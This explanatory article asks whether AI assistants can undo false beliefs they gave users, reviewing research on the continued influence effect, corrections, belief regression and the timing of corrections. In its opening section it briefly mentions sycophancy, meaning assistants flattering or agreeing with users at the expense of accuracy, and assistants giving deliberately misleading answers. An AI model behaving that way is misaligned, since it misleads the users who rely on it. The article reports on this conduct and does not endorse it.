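# Can an AI system undo false beliefs it earlier instilled in users?

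## What it means to undo a false belief

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give false answers. Some are plain errors. Others come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, or from instructions by someone who wants to mislead. Once the error is discovered, the same assistant, another one or the company that provides it can tell the user. Psychologists have studied for decades whether such corrections work. When people keep reasoning from a claim after learning that it was false, psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

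Suppose a woman who has just started taking iron tablets asks an assistant how to take them. The assistant tells her to take them with milk, because milk helps the body absorb iron. This is false, since the calcium in milk reduces iron absorption. She follows the advice for a week, then returns to the same conversation with another question. The assistant now tells her that its earlier answer was wrong and that water would have been better, and she accepts the correction. Whether the error is now gone depends on where one looks for it.

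### Four places where the error can remain

One place is the model itself, the large set of numbers that training produced and that the system uses to turn a text into a reply. The apology to the woman did not change those numbers, so the next person who asks about iron tablets may get the same wrong answer about milk.

The wrong advice also remains in the conversation after a correction. A model generates each reply from its context, which includes everything in the conversation so far, including both the wrong advice and the correction.

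Many assistants also save information about a user in a memory, which they supply to the model in later conversations. If the assistant saved a note such as "takes her iron with milk every morning" during that week, a new conversation may start with the note but without the correction.

The last place is the woman's mind.

A provider can retrain or replace the model, remove a message from a stored conversation, and delete or rewrite a note in saved memory. It cannot edit the user's mind directly and can only send her more text. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that new information discrediting an old claim does not erase the claim from memory. Instead, the two coexist and compete. In this respect, a mind is more like the conversation, where a correction is added alongside the error, than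 like the saved memory, where an entry can be deleted.

In writing on AI safety, "correction" refers only to correcting the system. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, propose a framework for developers who discover a danger after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the measures as restricting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, limiting its features or permitted uses, and shutting it down completely. These measures all act on the model or on access to it. Shutting down the model would protect the next person who takes iron tablets, but the woman it had already misled would still drink milk the next morning.

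### Correction, retraction, debrief and rollback

From here on, "correction" means any later statement that an earlier claim was false, with or without reasons. The simplest kind is a retraction, which withdraws the claim without replacing it, as in "Milk does not help the body absorb iron." This leaves the woman's original question unanswered. An alternative explanation replaces the false claim with a true account, here that calcium hinders iron absorption and that water does no harm.

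Researchers do not all use these terms the same way. Ecker and colleagues also use "correction" as the general term, covering both retractions and refutations, where a refutation explains why the claim was false. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* uses "correction" to mean only the refutation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, uses "debunking" to mean a correction combined with reasons or accurate information. A report that "corrections" worked may therefore refer to a one-sentence denial or a page of argument.

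In a debrief, researchers tell participants after an experiment that they were misled, and sometimes rebut each false claim. Under the American psychologists' code of ethics, researchers should explain any deception as early as is feasible. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes a list of four purposes: to remove the false beliefs (the "dehoax"), to relieve distress, to justify the deception to participants, and to let them withdraw their data. Only the dehoax concerns belief, so a researcher can fully achieve the other three and still leave participants misinformed. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* that debriefing relies on the assumption that disclosure undoes the effects of exposure to false information, and that researchers had seldom checked this.

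A rollback replaces a deployed model or update with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025. It changes the assistant's future answers, but by itself it does not change old conversations or saved notes, or notify anyone.

### Three ways to measure whether a belief is gone

Undoing a false belief does not require the person to forget the claim. *Debriefing works*, a follow-up to an experiment with fake news stories, asked participants separately whether they remembered each story and whether they believed it. The woman can remember the advice about milk without harm, as long as she neither believes it nor acts on it.

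The most common test is rated agreement, in which a researcher shows people a statement ("Milk helps the body absorb iron") and asks how far they agree, or how likely it is to be true. This fits the definition of belief that Lee and Albarracín (2025) use in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a judgment of how probable it is that a thing has some property or outcome. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, Siebert and Siebert (2024) measured opinions about remote work four times: before a fabricated article, after it, after its retraction, and after a further treatment meant to remove the article's remaining influence. Each time, they used a seven-point scale and four statements, balanced so that agreeing with all of them would not shift the score. They also changed the statements between measurements, since people who meet the same question twice may answer from practice or try to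 look consistent.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes a subtler problem with asking people whether they believe a claim. The question has to repeat the claim, which makes it more familiar but also strongly reminds the person of any correction she has read. She therefore rates the claim with the correction fresh in her mind, when she is most likely to judge it correctly.

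Inference questions avoid this by leaving the claim out. For example, a researcher might ask, "Your sister has started on iron tablets too. What should she have with them?" and check whether the answer draws on the false claim. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) asked such questions alongside two other sets, one on plain facts from the text and one on whether the person recalled the correction. The extra sets help distinguish people who forgot the correction from people who remember it but don't use it. They tried two forms of the inference questions. In one, people wrote free answers and trained coders scored them. In the other, people divided ten points among ready-made explanations. This form is quicker to score, but it loses some of the advantage over a rating because one of the options restates the false claim.

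The third measure is behaviour, meaning what the person does or refrains from doing. In the example, it is whether she pours the milk. In experiments, it has included how much people will pay for a product and whether they promote a post on social media. Researchers leave out this measure most often. *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, a review of 759 studies published from 2016 to 2022, found that 78 per cent measured belief and under 2 per cent measured behaviour, nearly all of it online, such as sharing an article. Fewer than 7 per cent reported any delay between the false claim and the measurement. So when a study finds that a falsehood did or did not affect people, the finding is usually based on a rating they gave within minutes of the claim.

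After a correction, a person can sincerely rate a false statement as unlikely and still give advice and act as if it were true. Suppose the woman, the day after the correction, rates the statement about milk at 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. When asked about her sister, she still recommends a glass of milk, because a question about tablets and breakfast reminds her of milk but not of the correction. The next morning she reaches for the carton herself. According to Lee and Albarracín, this last step can happen because attitudes, intentions and habits can become independent of the beliefs that first produced them. After a week of breakfasts, she drinks milk out of routine, without considering what she now believes about calcium.

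Her behaviour, though, has many causes, and the false belief is at most one of them, so it would be a mistake to treat behaviour as the true measure and the other two as rough substitutes. She might give up the milk because the carton is empty, while still believing that it helps. Or she might keep drinking it, knowing that she gets less iron that way, because the tablets upset her stomach without it.

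### Reversal share

Suppose a group of people rate the claim about milk three times, and the average is 20 out of 100 before the error, 70 after it and 30 after the correction. The reversal share is the fall in belief after the correction divided by the rise that the error caused:

reversal share = (belief after error − belief after correction) / (belief after error − belief before)

With these numbers, the ratio is (70 − 30) / (70 − 20) = 40 / 50 = 0.8, so the correction reversed four fifths of the error's effect. A ratio of 1 means belief returned to its starting level, and 0 means the correction changed nothing. The ratio is negative if belief rose further after the correction, and above 1 if belief ended lower than it began.

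The share of the belief change that was undone is hard to interpret when the error had little effect. If belief went from 20 to 24 and back to 21, the share is 0.75, but a one-point difference in the last rating would make it 0.5 or 1. An average can also hide differences between people. A share of 0.5 may mean that everyone came halfway back, or that half the group recovered completely and the rest did not change.

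The closest published measures to this one are two effects that Chan and Albarracín (2025) define in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In a study that follows the same people over time, the "correction effect" is the difference between belief after the error and belief after the correction (here 40 points), and the "misinformation persistence effect" is the difference between belief before the error and belief after the correction (here 10). The two add up to the whole rise in belief, so the reversal share is the correction effect divided by their sum. They also mention dividing one effect by the other. In this example, dividing the correction effect by the persistence effect gives 4, which converts to the same reversal share, 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Either calculation needs both effects from a single experiment, and only 28 per cent of the experiments they had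 reviewed reported both.

Their reply is part of a dispute that shows the problem with combining correction and persistence. Their earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, had counted persistence as negative and combined it with correction into one "debunking effect". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this pooled two distinct things. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared it to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and concludes that the diet had no effect by averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost. In his hypothetical example, a correction removes 20 points of belief and leaves 20, so the pooled figure is zero even though the reversal share is 0.5.

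Chan and Albarracín answer that they never suggested corrections had no effect, and that debunking a claim means falsifying it, which requires more than reducing belief in it. This defence is fair for readers who know that definition, but readers who see only the verdict "not successful" will think a partial correction had no effect.

### Residual influence

Residual influence is the remaining difference between people who were misled and corrected and comparable people who were never misled. The reversal share compares people with their own past. Residual influence compares them with others who had better luck, and the two can disagree, as in these invented ratings of the claim about milk:

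| Group | At the start | After the error | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled, then corrected | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Never misled, told nothing | 20 | no error | 20 |
| Never misled, given the right answer | 20 | no error | 5 |

The misled group has a reversal share of exactly 1. The residual influence is zero when the group is compared with people who heard nothing about iron and milk, but 15 points when it is compared with people who asked the same question and got the right answer.

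The gap arises because a correction carries information that would lower belief even in people who had never met the false claim. Ecker and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people who saw only the correction, without first seeing the false claim in the experiment, ended up believing the claim less than people who saw neither. A misled group that only returns to its starting level of belief may have needed the correction's full effect to get there.

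Whether a false belief counts as "undone" depends on the comparison group. Ecker and colleagues used four groups: one saw nothing, one saw only the claim, one saw only the fact-check, and one saw both. Connor Desai and Reimers also included people who read a correction without the original error, though the correction itself still exposes them to the false claim. For a user who got a wrong answer from an assistant, the fairest comparison is arguably with someone who got a correct answer to the same question, since the user would have received that answer if the assistant had not erred.

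A residual of zero on the ratings doesn't show that the error has stopped affecting behaviour. Suppose that a month later, 5 per cent of the people who got the right answer take their tablets with milk, compared with 25 per cent of those who got the wrong answer and then the correction. The error would still be influencing how people take their tablets, even if both groups gave the same ratings about calcium. A reversal share for this habit would require a record of how people took their tablets before the error, but these people had no tablets before they asked. The residual influence can still be calculated by comparing the two groups.

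The two figures can also differ in the opposite direction. If a popular video praising milk appears during the same week, belief may rise in every group, leaving the misled group above its starting level for a reason unrelated to the correction.

Data from real users seldom include the numbers needed for either calculation. Nobody asked the woman what she thought about milk before she opened the app, and people who got a right answer may differ from her in other ways, such as by asking a more careful question. An experimenter can take the first rating in advance and randomly choose who sees the error.

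## The warehouse fire experiments: why a withdrawn claim keeps its influence

Random assignment solves only part of the problem, because people may already hold beliefs about the subject. Psychologists who study corrections usually avoid this by inventing a subject. The standard story describes a fire in a fictional warehouse, so participants have no prior beliefs about details such as the contents of its closet. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used the story in an experiment in 1988, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan reworked it in the early 1990s, and researchers were still running versions of it thirty years later.

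### Thirteen messages about a fire

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. The early messages report an alarm at a wholesale stationer's, a fire out of control in the storage hall, and a fire captain's suggestion that a short circuit in a closet's wiring started it. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports about what was in the closet. Two groups of students read that it held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and a third group read that it was empty. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas cylinders would explain.

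In a second message, the investigator told the first two groups that the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read this straight after the claim, as message 6, and the other read it as message 12. It is a pure retraction, since it withdraws the claim about the paint and offers no other explanation for the smoke and the explosions.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions tested recall of facts from the messages, and ten called for inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two were about whether the students had noticed a correction. A coder who did not know which booklet each student had read counted the mentions of paint or gas cylinders, excluding any the student retracted.

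Students who never read the claim averaged 1.0 such mentions. Those who read both the claim and the correction averaged 3.5 when the correction came at once and 2.7 when it came late, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone in the late group recalled the correction, as did 90.9 per cent of the other group, and excluding the few who did not recall it left the pattern unchanged. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had already found that readers who saw a correction still drew on the paint and gas, whether the correction repeated the false claim or only alluded to it.

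The 1992 experiment had no group that read the claim without a later correction, so it could not measure the correction's effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added such a group in an experiment with 61 new students split into three groups. Students who saw no correction made an average of 3.88 inferences consistent with the claim about paint and gas cylinders. Those who read the correction made 3.40, and again the difference was not significant. The correction had almost no effect on this measure, although 80 per cent of the students who read it could recall it.

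When the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1 per cent of all 61 students named the paint and gas cylinders, even though one of the three groups had read the claim and never seen a correction. Yet 64.5 per cent had mentioned those materials at least once without qualification. A researcher who asked only the direct question would have concluded that hardly anyone relied on the claim.

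Some of the mentions of the paint may not be mistakes. "What could have caused the explosions?" is a question about possibilities, and a reader who knows only that the building held paper, envelopes and photocopiers has little else to suggest. The same investigator sent both messages, so the reader might also reasonably suspect that the first one was right. In the experiments, such a guess counts as continued influence, and so does an answer from someone who used the paint without thinking about the correction.

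### How large the effect is

The best-known version of the experiment is in Johnson and Seifert (1994), *Sources of the continued influence effect*. It found a difference of *d* = 1.52 between people who read the claim and its correction and people who never read the claim. The usual measure of effect size, *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large.

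Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online in French and found an effect less than half as large. Their 21 misled readers and 23 controls divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. The misled readers gave the false cause an average of 21.7 points out of 60. The controls gave it 15.8, close to the 15 it would get if the points were split evenly. The difference between the groups corresponds to a *d* of 0.69. With so few people the estimate is rough, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.3.

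The correction worked better in another online version, from 2018. Connor Desai and Reimers used the original messages but kept each one on the screen for at least ten seconds, and the retraction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the enforced reading time may have made people think harder about the correction.

In two more experiments from the same 2018 work, people who had read the claim and the correction referred to the paint no more often than people who had read only the correction. Although this could mean the correction fully worked, Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted it as continued influence in both groups, because the correction itself named the paint and gas cylinders and could have given the second group the idea. Laurent and colleagues doubt that there was continued influence, because people may mention paint without having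 read about it. To settle this, the experiments needed a group that read neither the claim nor a correction naming it, which would have shown how often people think of paint unprompted.

Meta-analyses of this literature support a smaller effect than the early experiments suggested. According to Laurent and colleagues, Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis found that the influence remaining after a correction is generally small and varies with the circumstances. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, which found that corrections reduce belief in misinformation by a moderate and statistically significant amount. The two results are consistent because the first measures what is left after a correction and the second measures what it removes. Neither average is a good guide to the effect of a particular message, since in the 1993 experiment the same correction could remove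 most of the influence or almost none of it, depending on what came with it.

### Failed retrieval or a gap in the story

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people who remember a correction still use the claim it withdrew.

According to the retrieval account, a claim and its correction compete in memory. A question about toxic fumes brings paint to mind automatically because people associate the two, but remembering that the claim about paint was later withdrawn takes deliberate effort. In one version of the account, people attach a mental label, "not true", to the original claim. If the effort to remember fails, they retrieve the claim without the label.

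The other account is that people understand a story by building a mental model of what happened and what caused what. In the fire story, the short circuit ignites the paint, the paint produces the fumes and the oily smoke, and the cylinders explode. The retraction removes the middle of this chain and leaves the fumes and explosions with no cause. A reader can accept as an isolated fact that the closet was empty, without rebuilding the rest of the model. When she then has to answer a question about the cause, she uses the old model because it explains the events more completely than the corrected version, even though it is wrong.

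If the gap is responsible, a false claim should persist most when it explains other things, and giving the reader a new cause should help them abandon it. Anything that makes the correction harder to connect with the claim should make the claim more persistent. If retrieval is responsible, the reader's answer depends on whether the claim or the correction comes to mind when the question is asked. Anything that makes the correction more memorable than the claim should then help, even if it makes the two harder to connect.

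The results from the third group in Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment support the idea that causes matter. This group read that the closet was empty from the start, and that the paint and gas cylinders were sold in a shop across the street, whose manager had raised the alarm. Later, 80 per cent could say what the shop sold, but they made an average of only 1.13 inferences that fitted those materials. Remembering the paint was evidently not enough to make people use it in their inferences. This evidence is indirect, however, because the group never read a claim that was later withdrawn. It shows that an irrelevant detail does not produce false inferences, but not whether an irrelevant falsehood is easier to correct.

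Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he*, came closer to testing that with claims about a person. Participants read 27 statements about the behaviour of a man called John. Most were neutral, such as that he liked to sing in the car. One was damning, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read a statement withdrawing it. The list has much less of a plot than the fire story, so removing one item should leave a smaller gap. Readers discounted the withdrawn claim completely in two of the three experiments, but in the third it still affected their impression of John.

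The gap account has trouble explaining these mixed results. The researchers had deliberately added a statement that the claim would explain, such as that John and his wife were seeing a marriage therapist, which should have made the claim harder to give up. Other findings suggest that fit with what people already believe may matter more. Mickelberg and colleagues cite one study in which a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting judgments of a patient after it was retracted. In another, a false report that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon had a lasting effect only on people from the opposing party. When an assistant has said something false about a named person, a retraction may therefore work completely or leave some of the claim's influence in place, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

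Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, tested the two accounts against each other by using a change of room to separate a claim from its correction. People tend to remember objects less well after walking through a doorway, apparently because memory divides experience into events and a change of place starts a new one. In the first experiment, 112 students read a news report in two parts. The first part might blame an emergency landing on extreme weather, and the second might attribute it to mechanical failure. Half the students read both parts in one room, while the other half moved between a dim, scented room with landscape posters and a bare white one. Everyone answered the questions in a third room.

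On the gap account, moving should have made the correction harder to connect with the claim and so increased the claim's influence. It made no difference in the first experiment, and in a second, where people moved between virtual rooms, it reduced the influence. Sanderson and colleagues regard this as more consistent with retrieval accounts, provided that the move helped people retrieve the correction rather than the claim. I wouldn't rely heavily on one null result and one positive one. The corrections in these reports also supplied a true cause, so the experiments tested whether people connect a correction with a claim but not how they respond when the cause is missing.

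Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. Sanderson and colleagues describe one study in which brain regions that help to combine information responded differently to retractions than to other statements as people took them in. There was no difference when people later answered questions, a pattern that favours a failure of updating. A follow-up study found no difference while people were taking in the statements and pointed to retrieval instead.

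In the newest study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles. The first article gave the cause of an event, such as a fire that someone had lit deliberately. In some pairs the second article gave a different cause, such as lightning, and some of these second articles also reminded readers of the original report. Readers put more effort into passages that corrected the cause, and reread unrelated details less. They read faster overall when given a reminder, which the researchers interpret as a sign that reminders help people combine the new information with the old.

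So readers do notice the conflict as they read, which they must do to update their picture of the event. It is less clear whether the withdrawn claim keeps its influence because that update fails. Longer reading times were only tentatively linked to less reliance on the withdrawn cause, and only when there was no reminder. Better readers benefited more from corrections, but reading skill could help people both revise a story and recall a correction later.

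The two accounts are compatible, as Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vaccination against misinformation*. A reader with a gap in her story has a reason to return to the old cause, and she does so more easily if the correction does not come to mind. For anyone writing a correction, it is more useful to know what happens when the correction supplies another cause, a result that both accounts can accommodate.

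### Supplying another cause

Johnson and Seifert's second 1993 experiment split 81 students into four groups of about twenty. Three groups read that someone had carelessly stored the paint and gas cylinders in the closet. The first of these never saw a correction. The second read that the closet had been empty, then read a list of the warehouse's ordinary supplies. The third read that the closet had been empty, then that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and several empty steel drums, which suggested arson. The fourth group read about the rags and drums but never about the paint.

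| What the students read | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Inferences that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then retraction and arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| No claim, arson evidence | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The first column gives the result that made the experiment famous. Even the students who never read the claim made 2.10 inferences that fitted it, because the coder also counted general remarks about carelessness and the closet. Reading the claim added 2.22 inferences to that baseline. The retraction alone removed 0.18 of these, or 8 per cent, while the retraction with the arson evidence removed 1.72, or 77 per cent. These percentages are effectively reversal shares, calculated between groups instead of over time. The 8 per cent figure is less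 secure than the 77 per cent, because the comparison group had read about arson and the group given only the retraction had not.

Memory for the correction does not explain the difference. In the group that read only the retraction, 95.2 per cent recalled it, compared with 75.0 per cent of those who also read about arson, yet the first group used the false claim more. A defender of the retrieval account could fairly reply that the arson evidence gave the second group a rival answer, which came to mind as readily as the paint did. The experiment therefore cannot decide between the accounts, although people often cite it as support for the gap account.

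The last column is less encouraging. Students who read the alternative explanation still made 3.25 direct mentions of the paint or gas, which closes only 7 per cent of the gap between the uncorrected group and the group that never heard of them. Some of these mentions may be harmless, because the count includes the students' written summaries, and someone retelling the messages in order could mention the paint without blaming it for anything. But a summary that leaves out the correction can mislead the next reader, even if its writer accepted the correction.

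Later studies disagree about how well an alternative explanation works. Mickelberg and colleagues cite work in which it eliminated the withdrawn claim's continued influence. Buczel and colleagues conclude from the literature that no known technique can do so, and that alternatives sometimes have no effect. In the 2018 online version of the fire story, 32 people read no correction, 21 read a retraction and 25 read a retraction with the arson evidence. Both corrections worked, and adding the alternative gave no clear further benefit. The data were nearly three times as likely if the two corrections were equally effective as if they differed, which Connor Desai and Reimers treat as only weak evidence. However, because the retraction worked on its own, the alternative had less influence left to remove.

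### Explaining how the error arose

A correction can also explain why anyone made the false claim. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. If the investigator first reports paint in the closet and then says that the closet was empty, a reader may wonder where the paint came from, and may give some weight to the first report until she knows. In *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested corrections that explained the first report. One stated that the warehouse had been expecting a delivery of paint and gas cylinders, which had not arrived. Another stated that the closet had really held cans of coffee and soda. These corrections had a marginal advantage over an unexplained one.

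Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, made the explanation more explicit and used a much larger sample. They presented the fire to 365 Americans as a series of posts from a fictional news outlet. They also rewrote the details so that the smoke and fumes pointed less strongly to paint, which partly answers the objection that readers of the original story were merely making a good guess. One group read no correction, another read a plain correction, a third read that the claim had been a genuine mistake, and a fourth read that it had been a deliberate lie. All participants then answered seven inference questions in their own words.

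All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas. Neither explanation had a detectable advantage over the plain correction, and the mistake and lie explanations did not detectably differ in effect. A second experiment gave the same result for the fire. It also tested a story about a van crash with the same structure, in which the continued influence was much weaker to begin with. Connor Desai and Reimers mention an earlier study by Green and Donahue with results that fit theirs. Readers in that study thought worse of an author who had invented a report than of one who had mixed things up, but the report kept influencing their beliefs equally in both cases.

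Explanations of this kind include "the model made an error", "language models sometimes generate incorrect information", and accounts of a fault in training. They give the source of the false answer without giving the correct one. Judging by the fire experiments, such a message should work about as well as a plain statement that the answer was wrong. That is better than silence, and it may help the user decide how far to trust the assistant's other answers. The woman with the iron tablets is more likely to change what she tells her sister if the correction mentions calcium and water.

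Applying these results to users of AI systems is an extrapolation. The readers in the experiments had not asked about the fire and had nothing at stake, whereas a user usually wants to know something and may act on the answer. She might therefore pay more attention to a correction, but she might also have relied more on the error before being corrected.

A true alternative explanation is not always available. Suppose an assistant tells a man that his new detergent is causing his rash, then discovers that the detergent does not contain the substance it had blamed. It can withdraw the claim, but neither it nor perhaps his doctor knows the real cause. Buczel and colleagues note that outside the laboratory a credible alternative is often impossible to find. If the assistant invented one, the man would again have a complete explanation, but it would rest on a new falsehood. The honest course is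 to tell him that the cause is unknown and suggest how he might find out, though the fire experiments did not test this kind of correction.

Warning people does not require knowing the true cause. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants who first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect later relied less on outdated information, but did not stop relying on it. According to Buczel and colleagues, combining a warning with an alternative explanation reduces the influence more than either does alone. The experimenters knew in advance which claim they would withdraw, but an assistant does not know which of its answers will turn out to be false. It would therefore have to warn everyone, including the many users who received correct answers.

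## When the correction comes and how often the error is repeated

A provider could put a warning above every answer, show one beside the answer, or correct errors after finding them. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) compared these three timings in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, using news headlines instead of an assistant's answers.

### Before, during or after reading

In two experiments, 2,683 people read 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. One group saw a tag, "true" or "false", on a separate screen before each headline. Another group saw the tag together with the headline, and a third saw it just after giving a rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same 36 headlines again, this time without tags.

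Tags shown after a headline reduced the number of headlines people misclassified a week later by 25.3 per cent, and tags shown alongside it by 8.6 per cent. Tags shown before it made little difference, with errors rising by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and falling by 5.7 per cent in the other.

These percentages reflect small changes in belief. On the four-point scale, tags shown after the headline lowered average belief in the false headlines by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could easily be chance. Tags shown after the headline did better overall mostly because they raised belief in the true headlines more. If the only aim is to remove a false belief, the experiments give good reason not to rely on a warning in advance, but little reason to prefer a correction after the claim to one beside it.

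The advance warning did surprisingly badly, since it gives the reader a chance never to believe the claim. If false claims persisted because people refuse to give up beliefs they have formed, warning them first should have worked best. Brashier and colleagues think the result better fits the retrieval account, in which people store both the claim and its correction, and the correction then fades. A tag shown after a reader rates a headline works like the answer to a quiz question, and people remember that kind of feedback well. They add that someone who scrolls past a headline without judging it might not get this benefit.

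A standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes doesn't identify which answers are wrong, whereas the tags marked the specific headlines that were false. There is therefore even less reason to expect the notice to protect the woman who asked about her iron tablets.

### A correction that arrives days later

In those experiments, every tag appeared within moments of its headline. Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, always presented the mistaken news report first and the correction either minutes or two days later. They found no evidence that the delay mattered. Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, reports that Miller and colleagues also found no overall difference between ten minutes and two days.

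The position of a tag determines whether a reader already knows a claim is false when she reads it. The longer the correction is delayed, the longer she treats the claim as true and the more time she has to draw other conclusions from it. An assistant that corrects itself a week later can't choose the tag's position, so only the research on delay applies to it.

Jia tested delays of up to a week, and the results were less reassuring. In the experiments, 86 students read short stories and then read a correction immediately, a day later or a week later. When the correction gave another cause, students who had waited a week relied more on the withdrawn claim in their inferences than the other two groups did. When the correction instead came from an authoritative source, students who had waited a week relied on the claim more than those who had waited a day, but not detectably more than those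 corrected immediately. Delay detectably affected belief ratings only when the correction gave another cause and the story had little relevance to the students' lives. These results are weak evidence because each group had about thirty students or fewer and, as Jia acknowledges, the experiments lacked proper control conditions.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections worked less well when time had passed since the error. But the studies with a delay may differ from those without one in other ways, and experiments that varied only the delay, up to two days, found no effect. Brashier and colleagues suggest that waiting might help, because learners sometimes remember delayed feedback better than immediate feedback. Waiting a day or two probably doesn't weaken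 the correction itself, but the effect of waiting a week or a month is uncertain.

Even if a late correction changes beliefs as much as an early one, it cannot undo what people did in the meantime. By the time the woman learns about calcium, she has already taken her tablets with milk for a week.

### Belief regression

A correction can also work at first and then wear off, which psychologists call belief regression. In all three of Rich and Zaragoza's experiments, participants' belief in the mistaken report rose again over the two days after the correction, although they still remembered reading the correction.

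Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, followed 612 Americans for a month. The participants rated 16 facts and 16 false claims, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). About two thirds of them then read corrections of the false claims and confirmations of the facts. Each correction took about 57 words to repeat the claim, call it false, cite a reputable source and explain what was wrong. Immediately afterwards, these participants believed 11.72 per cent of the false claims, meaning they rated them above 5. A month later they believed 27.42 per cent.

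The researchers also calculated how much of each correction's effect had disappeared:

regression index = (belief a month later − belief just after the correction) / (belief before the correction − belief just after it)

An index of 0 means the correction held completely, and 1 means belief returned to its level before the correction. For eight false claims that people initially found moderately believable, the average index was 0.49, so about half of the correction's effect was gone after a month.

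The reversal share after a month is the original share multiplied by (1 − *b*), where *b* is the index. In the invented ratings about milk, the correction reversed 0.8 of the error's effect. If belief then regressed at the rate of those eight claims, the share after a month would be 0.8 × 0.51, or about 0.41. A researcher who measured belief only on the day of the correction would report 0.8, about twice as much.

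Forgetting seems to explain most of this. In the month after the correction, the share of false claims that people believed and misremembered as confirmed facts rose from 4.13 to 15.59 per cent. The share they believed despite remembering that the researchers had called them false hardly changed, from 7.01 per cent on the first day to 6.19 per cent after a month. After adjusting for measurement error, differences in memory accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in regression between people.

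That figure may overstate the role of memory. Someone who no longer remembers whether a statement was labelled true or false may guess from what she now believes, which would inflate the measured agreement between memory and belief. Forgetting also cannot explain why beliefs returned in Rich and Zaragoza's experiments, because those participants still remembered the correction. Those experiments lasted two days and used news stories, while Swire-Thompson and colleagues used general claims and waited a month, so each finding may be right for a different stage or type of material.

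Belief in the facts faded too. For eight facts that people had initially doubted to a similar degree, the average index was 0.37, which was not significantly different from the 0.49 for false claims. People were apparently losing part of what they had just learned about both the facts and the false claims.

The effects of political fact-checks fade at least as quickly. In eight experiments during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants, researchers measured beliefs again after a week and, for six of the claims, after more than two weeks. The published article reported that 66 per cent of the initial effect remained after a week and 50 per cent after more than two. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9 and 34.3 per cent, and the second is no longer distinguishable from zero. Of the six corrections measured after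 more than two weeks, one kept almost all of its effect and the other five had no detectable effect left. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) also reports that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, in two experiments with 6,983 people.

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, found that a detailed account of why a claim was false produced a more lasting change than a brief statement that it was false. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* tested "accuracy reminders", which significantly extended the effect of a correction. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the reminders only asked people to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the fact-check. The effect weakened after about five to seven days without reminders,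 while people who received them were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. An assistant could easily send such reminders, but two weeks is a short time for advice about a tablet someone takes every day.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

An assistant that makes a false claim once may repeat it every time the subject comes up. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The effect occurs with both true and false statements. Researchers first observed it with obscure trivia and later with advertising claims and news headlines.

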